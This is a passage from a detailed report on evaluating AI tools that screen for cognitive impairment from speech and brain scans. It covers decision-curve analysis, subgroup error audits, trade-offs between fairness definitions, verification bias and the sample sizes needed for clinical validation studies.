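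Many researchers avoid this judgement by choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The tool scored higher on this index in Chicago (0.32) than in New York (0.28), even though it missed nearly twice the share of impaired patients in Chicago. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against the index because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine. The paper also rejects a fixed minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, because the number of false alarms at that sensitivity depends on specificity and prevalence.

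The F1 score, which Colonel's team reported beside the AUC, is not a good guide either. It ignores unimpaired patients whom the tool correctly does not flag. The team also reported the highest F1 score at any cut-off, 0.502 in New York, rather than the score at the cut-off a clinic would use. Flagging every patient there would have given 0.34. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures assessed by Van Calster and colleagues that failed both of their main criteria. It does not reliably reward correct risk estimates, and it does not properly account for the harm caused by errors.

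Colonel's team set a target PPV, which limits the number of false alarms for each impaired patient found. But PPV is an average across all flagged patients. Under the normal model, at 20% prevalence, a patient who only just reached the Chicago cut-off would have a risk of about 19%, well below the 32% average. To decide whether to test that patient, a doctor has to know the lowest risk worth investigating.

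### Decision curves

Decision-curve analysis starts from that risk, called the threshold probability. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain it with prostate biopsies in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

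Net benefit uses those odds to subtract false alarms from correct flags. For a threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = (impaired patients flagged)/n − (unimpaired patients flagged)/n × t/(1 − t)

A net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to finding six impaired people per 100 patients with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of thresholds that doctors and patients might reasonably use, and compares the tool with intervening on everyone and with intervening on no one.

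For the speech tool, the intervention is a MoCA. The table shows net benefit per 100 patients at 20% prevalence. Testing nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| Threshold | Most MoCAs worth doing to find one impaired patient | Test everyone | Tool at New York error rates | Tool at Chicago error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
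| 30% | about 3 | −14.3 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

A doctor willing to do 20 tests to find one impaired patient should skip the software and test everyone. At the Chicago error rates, testing everyone is still better for a doctor willing to do ten. The tool is most useful to a doctor willing to do about five.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to find the thresholds at which a tool is worth using. The tool beats testing nobody if its PPV is above the threshold, and beats testing everybody if the share of impaired people among unflagged patients is below it. In Chicago those figures are 32% and 11% at a prevalence of 20%, so the tool helps a doctor whose threshold lies between them. At a prevalence of 10%, the useful range is 5% to 17%.

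These calculations use two fixed sets of error rates. To draw a full decision curve, the developer would flag each patient whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, which requires calibrated risks. Colonel's outputs are probably not calibrated, because the team duplicated impaired patients in the training data. The cut-offs also suggest poor calibration, because in New York the three versions had similar sensitivities at different cut-offs (0.25, 0.39 and 0.28), so the same output does not correspond to the same risk in each version.

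The developer also has to find out what thresholds people would use. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. A MoCA is much less harmful than surgery, which is a reason for a low threshold, but it takes ten minutes that a family doctor may not have. Vickers' team note that developers can also subtract the burden of using the tool from its net benefit. Here, that burden would include asking patients to wear a microphone and handling objections to being recorded.

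### Two cut-offs and a middle band

A developer can use two cut-offs to sort patients into three groups. Patients below the lower cut-off count as low risk, those above the upper one count as high risk, and those in between have further assessment. Lima, Capstick and colleagues did this in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* (2025), using a classifier that scores the words people use to describe the Cookie Theft picture. They called scores up to 45% green, scores above 45% and up to 65% amber, and higher scores red.

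The team chose the bands by cross-validation on 166 ADReSSo speakers, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease. They looked for cut-offs that gave a high AUC and Youden index across the green and red bands, while leaving as few people as possible in the amber band. On the 71 people in the ADReSSo test set, excluding the amber group raised specificity from 83.3% to 96.7% and lowered sensitivity slightly, from 69.4% to 67.6%.

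The researchers then tested the unchanged classifier on 22 retirement home residents, 14 of whom counted as impaired by their MMSE scores. Eight of the 22 spoke Spanish, and GPT-4o translated their descriptions into English.

| Retirement-home residents | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, everyone included | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Green and red only | 53.0% | 73.5% |

Among impaired residents who received a definite answer, 47% were therefore green. The 53.0% leaves out everyone in the amber band, whom a clinic would assess further, so this does not mean that the bands caused the tool to miss more people.

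The main text does not give the size of the amber band for these residents, but it must have been large. If the single cut-off was 0.5, about four of the 14 impaired residents scored below it, and only they could have been green. Green results made up 47% of the definite answers, so if all four were green, about nine residents had a definite answer and about five were amber. If fewer were green, the amber band was even larger. These numbers are rough because the published percentages are averages over ten versions of the classifier.

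If accuracy is calculated without the amber group, a developer can raise it by widening the amber band. Developers should therefore also report the share of all patients who are amber and the share of all impaired patients who are green. The second figure is the true miss rate if every amber patient gets a proper assessment. In the retirement homes it was probably no more than about 30%, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 impaired people.

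Paper tests can also have an undecided band. Thomann, Berres and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, studied the MoCA at a memory clinic in Basel and proposed treating scores of 23 or below as probably impaired, 27 or above as probably healthy, and 24 to 26 as undecided. With these cut-offs, 65% of patients with mild impairment fell in the lowest band, 26% in the middle and 9% in the highest. *Usability of a Tablet-Based Cognitive Assessment Administered by Medical Assistants* describes a general-practice study that used the same cut-offs, with medical assistants giving the test on a tablet. The middle band is practical there because a patient who scores 25 can have a longer examination. For a speech tool, the obvious next step is the MoCA for both amber (undecided) and red (probably impaired) patients.

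### How a ten-minute paper test compares

At its original cut-off, which flags scores of 25 or below, the MoCA detected 86% of patients with mild impairment in Basel and cleared 63% of those with normal findings. The speech tool had almost the same specificity in Chicago but detected only 68% of impaired patients. However, the reference standards differ, because specialists in Basel diagnosed patients without using the MoCA, while the Chicago study tested only whether the speech tool predicted a low MoCA score.

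When a clinic uses the tool to decide who takes the MoCA, it misses every impaired patient whom either test misses. If the MoCA would find 86% of people with mild impairment, and the software sends only 68% of those people to take it, the two steps together find about 59%. Running the software first saves testing time, but it cannot find more people than giving everyone the MoCA.

The MoCA's cut-off also does not transfer well between populations. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* cites one validation study in which the best cut-off was 21 or below, with 81% sensitivity and 77% specificity. In a Japanese study, a cut-off of 25 or below gave 93% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Most of these studies took place in memory clinics, where the spectrum effect can make a test seem more accurate than it would be in general practice.

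False alarms can be a serious problem in general practice. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) use in general practice* reports that 62% of apparently symptom-free patients scored in the range for mild impairment. In an American primary-care study of 872 people with no earlier suspicion of impairment, the MoCA classed 20.8% as impaired. The first study's researchers suggest that difficulties during the test, which affected 22% of their participants, may explain the gap. They also warn that the MoCA can produce many false positives among people from varied cultural and language backgrounds.

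A brief test can have a high PPV in primary care if it flags only people with very low scores. *Cognitive Impairment and Dementia in Primary Care* describes a study in Crete in which 303 of 344 people (88%) with MMSE scores below 24 had MCI or dementia. But the 88% includes people with dementia, and it does not show how many people with MCI scored 24 or more.

### Is a modest tool better than no test?

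One argument for the speech tool is that most patients take no test at all. In an editorial on Colonel's study, described in *How Patients Speak May Signal Cognitive Impairment* (2026), Gabriela Meade and Hugo Botha of the Mayo Clinic give the usual reasons, such as short visits, and add that doctors believe existing tests are unhelpful. Software that listens to an ordinary visit would avoid some of these obstacles. Meade and Botha think it could change how and when doctors detect cognitive decline, if developers improve it further.

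Giving 1,000 patients a ten-minute MoCA would take about 167 hours. Testing only the 427 whom the tool flags would take 71 hours and, at 20% prevalence, would find 136 of the 200 impaired patients. Testing patients at random for the same 71 hours would find about 85, or about 51 fewer. A fairer comparison might be with a free alternative, such as asking every patient or a relative whether they have noticed a change, but Colonel's team did not test one.

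Some flagged patients will refuse the next step. If 66% did, as in the screening trial that the Task Force reviewed, the clinic would assess only 46 of the 136. Fewer might refuse a short test offered during the same visit, since the people in the trial were refusing a much longer assessment.

The main objection is that a negative result may falsely reassure people. At 20% prevalence, one in nine unflagged patients is impaired. A doctor who notices a patient struggling to follow a conversation might ordinarily give her a MoCA, but might not do so after seeing a negative result. If a tool misses 64 people, it harms only those whose doctors would otherwise have tested them. Colonel's study cannot show how often this would happen, because the researchers gave every participant the MoCA regardless of the tool's score.

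Repeating the test at later visits would catch some of the missed patients. If each visit gave an independent result, the tool would miss about 10% of impaired patients twice (0.318 × 0.318). The true share is probably higher, because an impaired person who speaks quickly and fluently this year may well do so next year, and the tool would miss them again. Repeat testing would also flag more unimpaired patients, about 60% of them at least once in two visits if the results were independent.

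A clinic could reduce false reassurance by showing doctors only positive results. Some would remain, because a doctor who knows the software is running may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is well.

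## Do some groups of patients get more errors than others?

Some groups do get more errors. One MRI classifier missed Black and Hispanic patients with dementia more than twice as often as White patients, and two speech classifiers did much worse on people over 80 than on younger people. There is less evidence about MCI, and almost none about patients with hearing loss or a past stroke.

Overall results can hide a high false-negative rate in a small group. Suppose a clinic has 900 patients with many years of schooling and 100 with little, and 20% of each group are impaired. A tool misses 27 of the 180 impaired patients in the larger group and 12 of the 20 in the smaller one. It misses 39 of 200 overall, so the developer can report a sensitivity of about 80%, even though the tool misses 60% of impaired patients with little schooling.

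A tool can have similar AUCs in different groups of patients and still make more errors in some of them. In *A4-MR* (2026), which tested brain-scan models on ADNI, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease was 0.889 in people under 70, 0.888 in people in their seventies and 0.899 in people aged 80 or over. *A4-MR* still concludes that every model it tested needs calibration that accounts for age before anyone uses it on brain scans. Brains shrink with age, so a cut-off that suits people in their sixties may flag too many healthy people in their eighties.

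### Schooling affects the speech, the score and the label

Wang and Zhong list education, dialect and mood among the things that alter speech measures. People who left school early may use fewer rare words and shorter sentences, which transcript tools treat as signs of impairment. The tools can therefore flag a healthy person with little schooling, and may miss a retired teacher who has lost a good deal of vocabulary. For this reason, Wang and Zhong think speech measures may be better for tracking one person over time than for comparing people at one time.

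Schooling also raises scores on paper tests, which is a problem when such a test is used to label people as impaired or healthy. Suppose healthy people with a long education average 27 on the MoCA, healthy people with little schooling average 24, and impairment lowers anyone's score by 4 points. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5. The table shows how three ways of setting the cut-off would label people with little schooling.

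| Basis of the cut-off | Cut-off | Healthy people labelled impaired | Impaired people labelled impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below healthy people with a long education | 24.5 | 58% | 96% |
| One standard deviation below healthy people with little schooling | 21.5 | 16% | 73% |
| The same, but a quarter of the "healthy" sample has undiagnosed impairment | 20.0 | 5% | about 50% |

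The first cut-off would label only 16% of healthy people with a long education as impaired. If 10% of each group were really impaired, it would label 22% of the better-educated group and 62% of the less-educated group as impaired. A classifier trained on those labels could do well by learning to recognise how much schooling people had.

Adjusting for education removes most of these false labels, but it also misses more real impairment, as the second row shows. The third row is worse because the comparison sample includes undiagnosed patients, who lower its average and widen its spread. With a norm built on that sample, some people with little schooling who are ill score in the normal range. This could realistically happen, since most MCI goes undiagnosed and people with less education have a higher risk of dementia.

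Colonel and colleagues adjusted their MoCA labels for education, but did not report how many labels this changed or how the tool's errors varied with education. Lowering the MoCA cut-off from 26 to 24 for everyone, as some doctors do, does not remove the gap between education groups.

### The dispute over race-based norms

Average scores also differ between ethnic groups, even among people whom researchers class as cognitively normal. Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, report MMSE scores for such people from NACC and a related imaging collection. White participants averaged 29.0, while Black and Hispanic participants averaged 27.9. A cut-off one standard deviation below the White average would label roughly 16% of the healthy White participants as impaired, compared with about 46% of the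 other two groups. (These percentages assume a normal distribution, which is only approximate for a test that stops at 30.)

Supporters of race-based norms want to prevent these false labels, which can frighten healthy people and lead to needless tests. Supporters add that adjusting for years of education is not enough, because many older Black Americans attended underfunded segregated schools, where a year of schooling provided less than it did elsewhere.

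Opponents reply that race is a crude stand-in for schooling, income, health and discrimination. Some of these also harm the brain, so a race-based norm can count real damage as normal, as in the third row of the table. It also means that a Black patient must score lower than a White patient to be classed as impaired. In 2021 the National Football League agreed to stop using such norms in its concussion settlement, where they had made it harder for Black former players to qualify for payments. Under-detection is already a problem. Spens, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, note that older Black adults in the US have more cognitive disorders and that doctors detect fewer of them.

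Ho's data partly support the opponents. In the study's other two cohorts, ADNI and a Texas research centre, healthy White, Black and Hispanic participants averaged 29.1, 28.7 and 29.0. Their years of schooling were also closer (16.6, 15.9 and 15.8) than in the first set (16.6, 15.4 and 14.0). Recruitment rules may partly explain this, but the size of the gap evidently depends on who takes part.

A developer can adjust for years of schooling, reading ability and the language of the test without using race. A better reference standard would also include a relative's account of whether the patient has declined, as the CDR does, although getting this takes longer than a paper test.

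### Audits of speech tools

The broadest audit uses recordings from PREPARE, a competition run by the US National Institute on Aging. The full set contained 2,058 speakers, of whom 1,140 were healthy, 268 had MCI and 650 had Alzheimer's disease. Most recordings lasted 30 seconds. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) tested two classifiers that assigned each of 412 of these speakers to one of the three classes. The table shows the share of each class labelled correctly, averaged over the three classes, so guessing would score about 33%.

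| Group | SpeechCARE | Whisper-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Men | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| Oldest group (over 80) | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Graduate degree | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 47.9% |

The classifiers correctly labelled roughly 77% to 83% of people with MCI in the younger groups, but only 12.2% and 14.4% in the oldest group. The oldest group's percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people, of whom the classifiers found two or three per training run on average. Two out of 18 has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 33%. The published intervals are much narrower because they show variation between five training runs, not the uncertainty from testing so few patients. Some of the missed people may have been labelled as having Alzheimer's disease, in which case a clinic would still have assessed them.

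The poor result for graduates is unexpected, but the data on education are weak. Education level was missing for 35% of participants, and the researchers estimated it from age, sex and language. Few participants had graduate degrees. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether people with little schooling get more errors.

The Spanish result may have more to do with the task than the language, because over 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud. Whisper also transcribed Spanish less accurately, with a word error rate of 35%, compared with 13% for English, in small samples the team checked. Spens's team say speech recognition also does worse on the dialects of Black patients, but Haghbin's team could not test the effect on diagnosis because only about 8% of PREPARE participants had their race recorded.

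*Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) compares women and men in more detail, using the Pitt corpus. The researchers removed the interviewer's speech, reduced the noise and trained classifiers on the sound alone. In a balanced set of 156 people, sensitivity was 74% for both sexes, but specificity was 73% for women and 86% for men. The AUC was 0.769 for women and 0.824 for men.

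Gulzar's team call the difference in specificity statistically significant, but their test compares five overlapping splits of the same people. The data included only 39 healthy women and 39 healthy men. Even if the team had tested each person once, the interval for the 13-point difference would run from about −5 to +31 points. The patients also had an average MMSE score of about 18, so the result concerns dementia more than MCI.

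Human listeners made the opposite error. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 Chinese listeners judged male speech to be that of someone with Alzheimer's disease more often than female speech. Pitch could also work against men in the New York study, because men usually have lower voices. Colonel's team built a simpler model to see which features mattered, and in that model higher values on pitch-related measures pointed towards healthy cognition.

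The New York study could have shown much more about subgroup errors. About a third of its participants were Black and a quarter were Hispanic, and the researchers asked everyone how well they spoke English. But the main text of the preprint doesn't report sensitivity or specificity for any of these groups, so error rates among second-language speakers remain unknown.

Depression can slow speech and flatten the voice, so a tool might wrongly flag a depressed person who has no cognitive impairment. Gulzar's classifier made no such errors in two of the three versions of the data, but these included only ten depressed people without cognitive impairment. Even with all ten classified correctly, the true specificity for this group could be as low as about 69%.

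None of these audits reports errors separately for people with hearing loss or a past stroke. Hearing loss can lower a MoCA score because the examiner reads the instructions and word list aloud, so it can affect the label as well as the conversation. A stroke can slur speech without affecting memory, or it can cause real cognitive impairment. Developers need to record both conditions to tell whether errors are more common in these patients.

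### Audits of brain-scan tools

Ho's team compared an MRI classifier's errors in White, Black and Hispanic people. They selected 142 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 142 cognitively normal people from each group, and matched the groups for age and sex. The classifier used the volumes of 144 brain regions. These are the shares of people with dementia whom it missed, including results for RegAlign, a correction method the team developed:

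| Training data | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 11.5% | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| White participants only | 17.9% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| All three groups, with RegAlign | 10.3% | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| White participants only, with RegAlign | 10.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |

Balanced training data did not remove the gap. With 142 patients in each group, the 18.5-point difference between Black and White patients in the first row has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 28 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

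The cause is less clear, because the researchers did not match the groups on schooling or severity. In the larger collection that supplied most participants, White people with dementia averaged 21.0 on the MMSE, while Black and Hispanic people averaged about 18. More impaired patients should be easier to detect, yet the classifier missed Black and Hispanic patients more often. Their MMSE scores may partly reflect schooling or language, in which case their brains may have shrunk less than the scores suggest. Some may have had blood-vessel disease, which can impair cognition without the usual Alzheimer's pattern of shrinkage. The errors could therefore come from the diagnoses as well as the classifier.

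Networks can also learn a patient's sex or race from the scan. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise both from ADNI scans with the skull removed. The networks did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93 for sex and 0.77 to 0.81 for identifying Black participants. The team then skewed the training data so that, for example, most Alzheimer's patients were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Performance fell, especially at recognising Alzheimer's disease.

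This experiment shows that a network can use sex as a shortcut when sex predicts diagnosis in the training data, but not how much networks trained on ordinary ADNI data do so. The evidence on race is weaker because the ADNI data included only 85 Black participants, 17 of them in the test set. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that networks trained to recognise disease in chest, eye and skin images also encoded age, race and sex, so the issue is not limited to brain scans.

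*Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the sensitivity of current models differs between men and women, particularly as people move from normal cognition to MCI. *A4-MR* found no significant difference by sex or age in AUC for distinguishing MCI from normal cognition, but error rates at a single cut-off could still differ.

Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, tried to remove sex bias from models that distinguish MCI from Alzheimer's disease, using data from 757 people in ADNI. Before correction, the difference between women's and men's error rates in their logistic regression model was −0.036 (interval −0.19 to 0.13), where 0 means equal rates. Because the interval includes 0, the data did not establish that the model was biased. After correction the difference was −0.003, but only eight people's results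 had changed from wrong to right. The models used MMSE scores and measures of daily function as well as scans, so the study provides little evidence about bias in the scans themselves.

People with little schooling are also hard to include in audits of ADNI. *AdaptAD* (2026) compares results by education but splits participants at 16 years of schooling, roughly the time it takes to finish college. Its lower group therefore combines people who nearly finished college with anyone who left school at 14.

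### Why a tool cannot be equally fair in every way

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes several definitions of fairness that a developer could use when correcting a real difference found in an audit. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, equalised odds requires the same sensitivity and specificity, and predictive parity requires the same PPV. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy all three.

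The reason is arithmetic. For a group with prevalence p,

false-positive rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If sensitivity and PPV are the same in two groups, the false-positive rate has to rise with prevalence. Take one group in which 10% of people are impaired and another in which 25% are:

| Group | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% impaired | 70% | 18% | 30% |
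| 25% impaired, same sensitivity and PPV | 70% | 54% | 30% |
| 25% impaired, same sensitivity and false-positive rate | 70% | 18% | 56% |
| 25% impaired, same false-positive rate and PPV | 23% | 18% | 30% |

In the second row, a flagged patient has the same chance of impairment (PPV) in both groups, but the tool sends more than half of the healthy people in the higher-prevalence group for further assessment. In the third, healthy people in both groups have the same chance of a false alarm, but a flagged patient's chance of impairment is 30% in one group and 56% in the other. In the last row, the tool has the same PPV and false alarm rate in both groups because it misses 77% of impaired people in the higher-prevalence group.

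*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* rightly calls this a policy choice, because no calculation can determine whose errors matter more. There is a good case for the third option when a tool only decides who takes a MoCA. Doctors can learn that a flag means different things in different groups, but they may never notice a patient the tool misses.

Before choosing, the developer should check whether the difference in prevalence is real. In the schooling example, true prevalence was 10% in both groups, but labelling error made it appear to be 22% in one and 62% in the other. Tuning a tool to match those figures would build the labelling error into it.

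### What the remedies cost

Recruiting more widely is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Spens's team set out to record Black patients aged 60 and over receiving home health care in New York. A trained research assistant phoned patients, explained the study in everyday language, visited their homes to give the CDR and MoCA, and called again a few weeks later. Patients received $50 for completing the assessment, and clinicians received $80 for recording two visits.

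Of 246 patients contacted, 135 declined and the team could not reach another 40. Sixty completed the assessment, and 55 of them were eligible. At that rate, a study would have to contact about 1,800 patients to get 400 participants. Health problems were the most common reason for refusing (35%), followed by lack of interest (30%). Only 7% of those who declined cited scepticism about research, AI or recording. Of the 55 eligible patients, 54 agreed to have a clinician's visit recorded.

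Even this careful study missed some of the patients a screening tool would be used on. Non-participants were more likely to have frequent pain, take at least five medicines and need help reading medicine labels. The study also excluded people with significant sensory impairments or major psychiatric or neurological conditions, so it cannot fill the gaps in evidence on hearing loss, severe depression or stroke. Its labels also need careful interpretation, because a MoCA score of 18 to 25 could place someone in the impaired group even with a CDR of 0, although a neurologist had to confirm the classification.

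Reweighting needs no new recordings. Haghbin's team calculated how common each combination of group and diagnosis would be if the two were unrelated, then divided that by its actual share to get the weight for each training example. If 35% of speakers are over 80 and 13% have MCI, about 4.6% would be expected to be over 80 and have MCI. If only 2.3% are in that category, each of them counts twice. Reweighting raised the score for the oldest group from 46.2% to 59.4% in SpeechCARE and from 46.5% to 55.1% in the Whisper-based classifier.

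Reweighting to reduce one gap between groups can open another. In SpeechCARE, women and men had almost the same scores before reweighting. The best reweighted version for sex raised women's score to 72.0% and men's to 62.1%, so the difference grew from half a point to about ten points. Reweighting also cannot add missing variety to the training set. If the set contains five people over 80 with MCI, counting each of them four times still provides only five voices.

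RegAlign, Ho's method, needs some labelled scans from the group underrepresented in the original training data. It gives extra weight to hard cases, balances the diagnoses and brings average predictions for people with the same diagnosis closer together across groups. It greatly reduced the gaps between groups in how often dementia was missed, but when the team trained only on Hispanic participants, it also raised the false-positive rate for that group from 15.4% to 18.3%. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces the gaps in missed MCI.

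Group-specific cut-offs require no retraining. In Haghbin's Whisper-based classifier, they raised the oldest group's score to 59.3%, but the score for people aged 46 to 65 fell to 68.3%. They cannot correct a tool that is worse at telling impaired from unimpaired people in one group. For example, under the normal model used earlier, raising the cut-off for women in the Pitt corpus to match men's specificity of 86% would lower women's sensitivity from 74% to about 57%. A clinic also has to know each patient's group and find enough impaired people in it to choose a reliable cut-off. Many patients belong to more than one group. Age is easy to record and plausibly affects the tool's output. Using race is harder to defend, for the same reasons as in the dispute over norms.

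Finally, a developer can withhold the result from patients for whom the tool is unreliable or untested. This avoids giving them a misleading score but denies them any benefit the tool offers. If the software withholds results when a recording is unlike its training data, it will probably do so most often for groups that researchers rarely recruited. The clinic would have to offer those patients a MoCA or a longer assessment, and the developer would have to report how many people in each group received no result.

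## How is a tool tested in clinics before doctors rely on it?

Researchers run the finished tool on ordinary patients, keep its scores from everyone who treats or assesses the patients, and measure its accuracy by comparing the scores with a reference standard. Finding out whether the tool makes patients better off takes a randomised trial. After launch, the clinic has to keep checking the tool's accuracy because it can change.

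### The steps of a validation study

1. The developer fixes the tool. Before the first patient joins, a dated protocol sets the software version, the equipment, the cut-off and the rule for rejecting a bad recording or scan.
2. The researchers choose several clinics that differ in their patients' schooling and languages, and in their rooms and equipment.
3. They invite consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible in the order they attend, and note how many refuse.
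4. The tool scores each patient, but nobody at the clinic sees the score.
5. Within a few weeks, a specialist who doesn't know the score assesses the patient. A long gap would add errors, because some people with MCI return to normal.
6. The researchers count every failed recording, unusable scan and missed assessment.
7. They report errors for each clinic and each group of patients as well as overall.
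8. If the predicted risks are wrong or the cut-off misses too many people, the developer adjusts them and repeats the test on new patients.

Recruiting ordinary patients is hard. In *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening prior to primary care*, Thompson, Eaton and colleagues (2026) studied a ten-minute online test that patients in Rhode Island took before an annual check-up. The team emailed about 80 family doctors, and five took part. Letters to 613 patients led to about ten eligibility interviews, and 33 referrals from the doctors led to about the same number. The 32 people who joined had more schooling than the state average and were probably more comfortable with computers than most patients.

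A study of the speech tool Accexible recruits people over 60 who attend ordinary consultations in Bogotá, according to the trial directory Syfrah. The entry describes a "non-probability" sample, which could mean consecutive patients or whoever the staff chose to ask. Only consecutive enrolment would prevent staff from skipping patients who seem confused or hard to record.

Results for each clinic matter because the average across clinics may not match the result at any of them. The speech score that König and colleagues tested did better in Sweden than in Germany, but the German participants took the test by phone, so a doctor planning to use it that way would want the German figure.

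### Why nobody sees the scores

During a silent run, the software stores its scores where doctors and patients cannot see them. Care goes on as usual, so an untested tool cannot cause a needless referral or reassure someone who is ill.

Hiding the scores also protects the measurement of the tool's accuracy. A specialist who knows the tool's result may interpret a borderline memory test as impairment if the tool flagged the patient, and as normal if it did not. This moves the diagnosis towards the tool's answer and makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

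The researchers should still pass on the results of their own assessments. Thompson's team went through the MoCA results with each participant, reported impaired scores to the family doctor and offered a referral to a memory clinic.

A silent run also reveals practical faults, such as a microphone battery that dies by the afternoon or a network that drops long recordings, but it cannot show how doctors will respond to a flag.

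### Verification bias

Specialist assessments are expensive, so researchers may be tempted to assess only the patients whom the tool flags. This causes verification bias, an error that arises when the result of a test affects who gets the reference assessment. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients, 150 of them impaired:

| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 200 | 300 |
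| Not flagged | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If specialists assess only the 300 flagged patients, they find 100 impaired people but miss the 50 the tool did not flag. Sensitivity then appears to be 100%, when it is actually 67% (100 of 150). The PPV of 33% is still correct because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

The researchers can correct the error without assessing everyone. They assess all 300 flagged patients and a random sample of the others, then scale up:

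estimated misses = impaired people found in the sample × (unflagged patients ÷ unflagged patients assessed)

Suppose researchers assess 140 of the 700 unflagged patients, or one in five. On average they will find ten impaired people. Each represents five in the full unflagged group, so the tool missed an estimated 50. With 100 impaired patients correctly flagged, its estimated sensitivity is 100/(100 + 50), or 67%. This takes 440 assessments instead of 1,000.

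Assessing only a sample of the unflagged patients makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. By chance, the sample of 140 could easily contain five impaired people or 15, which would put estimated sensitivity at 80% or 57%. Assessing 350 unflagged patients would usually keep the estimate between about 61% and 73%.

The correction works only if the sample is random. If doctors pick the 140 unflagged patients who worry them most, they might find 20 impaired people. Multiplying by five would give 100 misses and a sensitivity of 50%, which is too low. Refusals can make the estimate too high if people who suspect a memory problem avoid the assessment.

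Researchers can assess a larger share of the patients who scored just below the cut-off, where they expect more missed cases, as long as they weight the results. If they assess half of those patients and a tenth of the patients with lower scores, each impaired person they find counts as two in the first group and as ten in the second.

The European research project PREDICTOM is following up both people its software rates as higher-risk and people it rates as lower-risk. The software combines health and lifestyle risks with cognitive test results, which it compares with those expected for the person's age, sex and education. According to PREDICTOM's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia*, 1,180 people had completed the home tests by May 2026, and the researchers had identified 189 higher-risk and 202 lower-risk participants for possible follow-up. The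 team can estimate how many people the software misses if the 202 are a random sample of everyone rated lower-risk, but the estimate will be too low if they are the people with the very lowest risks.

### How many patients a study needs

The number of impaired patients determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the usual formula for a 95% interval is

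n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the tool's sensitivity is 85%, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 196 impaired patients (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15/0.0025). Researchers can't identify these patients in advance, so at 15% prevalence they have to enrol about 1,310 patients to find them.

| Margin of error | Impaired patients | All patients at 15% prevalence | All patients at 10% prevalence |
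|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 330 | 490 |
| 5 points | 196 | 1,310 | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 545 | 3,630 | 5,450 |

A study needs as many patients again for each additional group it must measure with the same precision. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points both in people with little schooling and in people with more, it needs about 2,620 patients, half from each group. If only one patient in ten has little schooling, the researchers would have to enrol about 13,100 consecutive patients to find enough people with little schooling. Adding clinics where such patients are common would cost much less.

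The formula is also accurate only if the tool's errors are independent from patient to patient. Patients at the same clinic share a room, a microphone and often an accent, so errors within a clinic tend to be correlated. With 20 impaired patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as many patients. That raises the total from 1,310 to about 1,800, before any allowance for dropouts or for the uncertainty added by assessing only some unflagged patients.

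Even a study of this size can't measure the tool's accuracy precisely at a single clinic. If the tool flags 17 of a clinic's 20 impaired patients, its sensitivity there is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. Comparing clinics can therefore reveal a site where the tool performs very badly, but not small differences between sites.

Some speech studies have been far smaller. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, includes a Hungarian study by Balogh and colleagues that compared 25 people with MCI and 25 without. Measuring the time people took to move from one word to the next correctly identified 24 of the 25 with MCI, a sensitivity of 96%, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. A much larger study by Amini and colleagues included 387 people with MCI from the Framingham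 Heart Study, a long-running American cohort.

### Recordings that fail

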